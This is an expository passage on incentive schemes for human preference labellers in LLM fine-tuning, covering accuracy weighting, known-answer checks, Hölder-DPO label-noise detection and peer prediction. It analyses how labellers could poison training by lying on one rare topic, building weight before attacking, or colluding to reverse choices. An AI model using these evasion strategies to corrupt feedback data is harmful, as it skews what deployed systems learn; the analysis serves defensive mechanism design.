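A site that doesn't want to charge labellers can reward them with influence. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, describe a system that trains in rounds. For each question in a round, every labeller gives a probability that answer A is better than answer B. The system trains on the weighted average of these probabilities and then learns from its customers which answer was better. It multiplies each labeller's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α sets how much errors reduce the weight.

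Hao and Duan assume that labellers want as much total weight over time as possible. Labellers with that goal do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a labeller believes that A has an 80 per cent chance of being better. Reporting 80 per cent gives an expected squared error of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Reporting 100 per cent to sound more convincing raises it to 0.2 × 1² = 0.20.

The median rule no longer encourages honesty in this setting, because Hao and Duan assume that a labeller gains weight only if their report is selected. Labellers then have a reason to agree on a common number, which need not match anyone's opinion, so that each has an equal chance of selection. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that labellers care about what the system does, and under that assumption the median rule discourages lying.

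After T rounds with N labellers, the system's total squared error exceeds that of the most accurate labeller by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). The excess per round therefore shrinks to zero, but slowly. With five labellers and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.27 per round, which is more than the 0.25 error of a person who always answers "50 per cent". Reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 2,900 rounds, or 56 years of weekly training. Real performance may be better than the bound. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, the weights reflected the labellers' accuracy within 100 rounds.

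Kleine Buening and colleagues object that labellers care about the final system, not about their weight. This matters most for rare topics. With five labellers, 100 rounds and 50 questions per round, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12. A labeller who answers 49 questions honestly and lies about the one about their own product loses at most an extra 0.24 per cent of their weight in that round, a small loss for someone with a stake in the product.

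The method also needs an outcome that shows which answer was better. Hao and Duan assume that labellers expect customers to share their preferences. A labeller who dislikes jokes about illness but knows that most customers enjoy them would keep more weight by predicting what customers prefer than by reporting their own preference. If the labeller reports honestly, the method gradually stops counting their reports.

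Accuracy weighting does resist crude sabotage. If a saboteur's average squared error is 0.6 and an honest labeller's is 0.2, the saboteur's weight falls to less than 1 per cent of the honest labeller's within 100 rounds at the same α. The proof of the bound doesn't assume that the other labellers are honest, so the bound holds as long as the most accurate labeller is honest. But the bound limits only the average error, so a patient saboteur could build up weight with honest answers before attacking a single topic.

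### Checks against known answers

Many employers of labellers mix in questions whose answers they already know. A labeller who wants to keep the job and can't recognise these questions has to answer every question carefully. These checks catch random clicking quickly, but a strategic labeller who lies about one topic is harder to find.

Suppose a labeller who would otherwise agree with the known answers 90 per cent of the time reverses every choice about advice to see a doctor, which comes up in 1 per cent of comparisons. Overall agreement falls by only 0.8 percentage points. With randomly chosen checks, the site would need more than 5,000 before this drop exceeded two standard errors. Ten checks on advice to see a doctor would usually be enough to detect the reversal, so a site should concentrate its checks on topics where labellers have a reason to lie. Targeted checks also work against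 saboteurs, as long as they can't tell which questions are checks.

*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, 2025) presents Hölder-DPO, a method that detects wrong labels without a set of known answers. It detected substantial noise in the public HH-RLHF dataset, and removing the suspect labels improved the results of several training methods. But without known answers, a method can assess a label only by how well it fits the other data, so it may discard an honest minority's rejections. It also gives labellers no reason to be honest unless their pay depends on the result.

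### Paying labellers for agreement

Peer prediction pays labellers according to how their answers compare with other labellers' answers, so the site doesn't need to know the right answer. Paying only for agreement would encourage everyone to choose the first answer every time. To prevent this, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed in 2013 subtracting the rate at which two labellers agree on different questions from the rate at which they agree on the same question.

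Suppose that honest labellers pick the better answer 90 per cent of the time, independently of each other, and that the better answer comes first in half the pairs. The results for two labellers, as a share of the maximum agreement, are as follows:

| What the two labellers do | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Score that determines their pay |
|---|---|---|---|
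| Both are honest | 82% | 50% | 32% |
| Both always choose the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| One is honest and one reverses every choice | 18% | 50% | −32% |
| Both reverse every choice | 82% | 50% | 32% |

The last row shows that the payment doesn't stop saboteurs who work together if the site compares them only with each other. Random pairing helps if most of the other labellers are honest.

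Peer prediction assumes that labellers want money and have no stake in what the system learns. A labeller who does have a stake can again lie about a rare topic and lose little pay. Reversing every choice on 1 per cent of the questions lowers the labeller's score from 32 to 31.4 per cent, which cuts their pay by about 2 per cent. The scheme also assumes that honest people tend to agree, so someone who sincerely rejects an answer that most others like earns less for saying so.

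Careful comparison takes effort, and an annotator may prefer to guess. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan model annotators who choose both how hard to work and whether to report truthfully. They define three properties a scheme could have that would encourage faithful feedback.

Incentives can't reveal a preference that a labeller doesn't have. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether labellers' answers express real preferences before deciding how to combine them. When the researchers removed the least consistent labellers from their data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Paying labellers for agreement gives those without an opinion a reason to guess what others will say, and the site's operators could mistake the resulting agreement for a shared preference.
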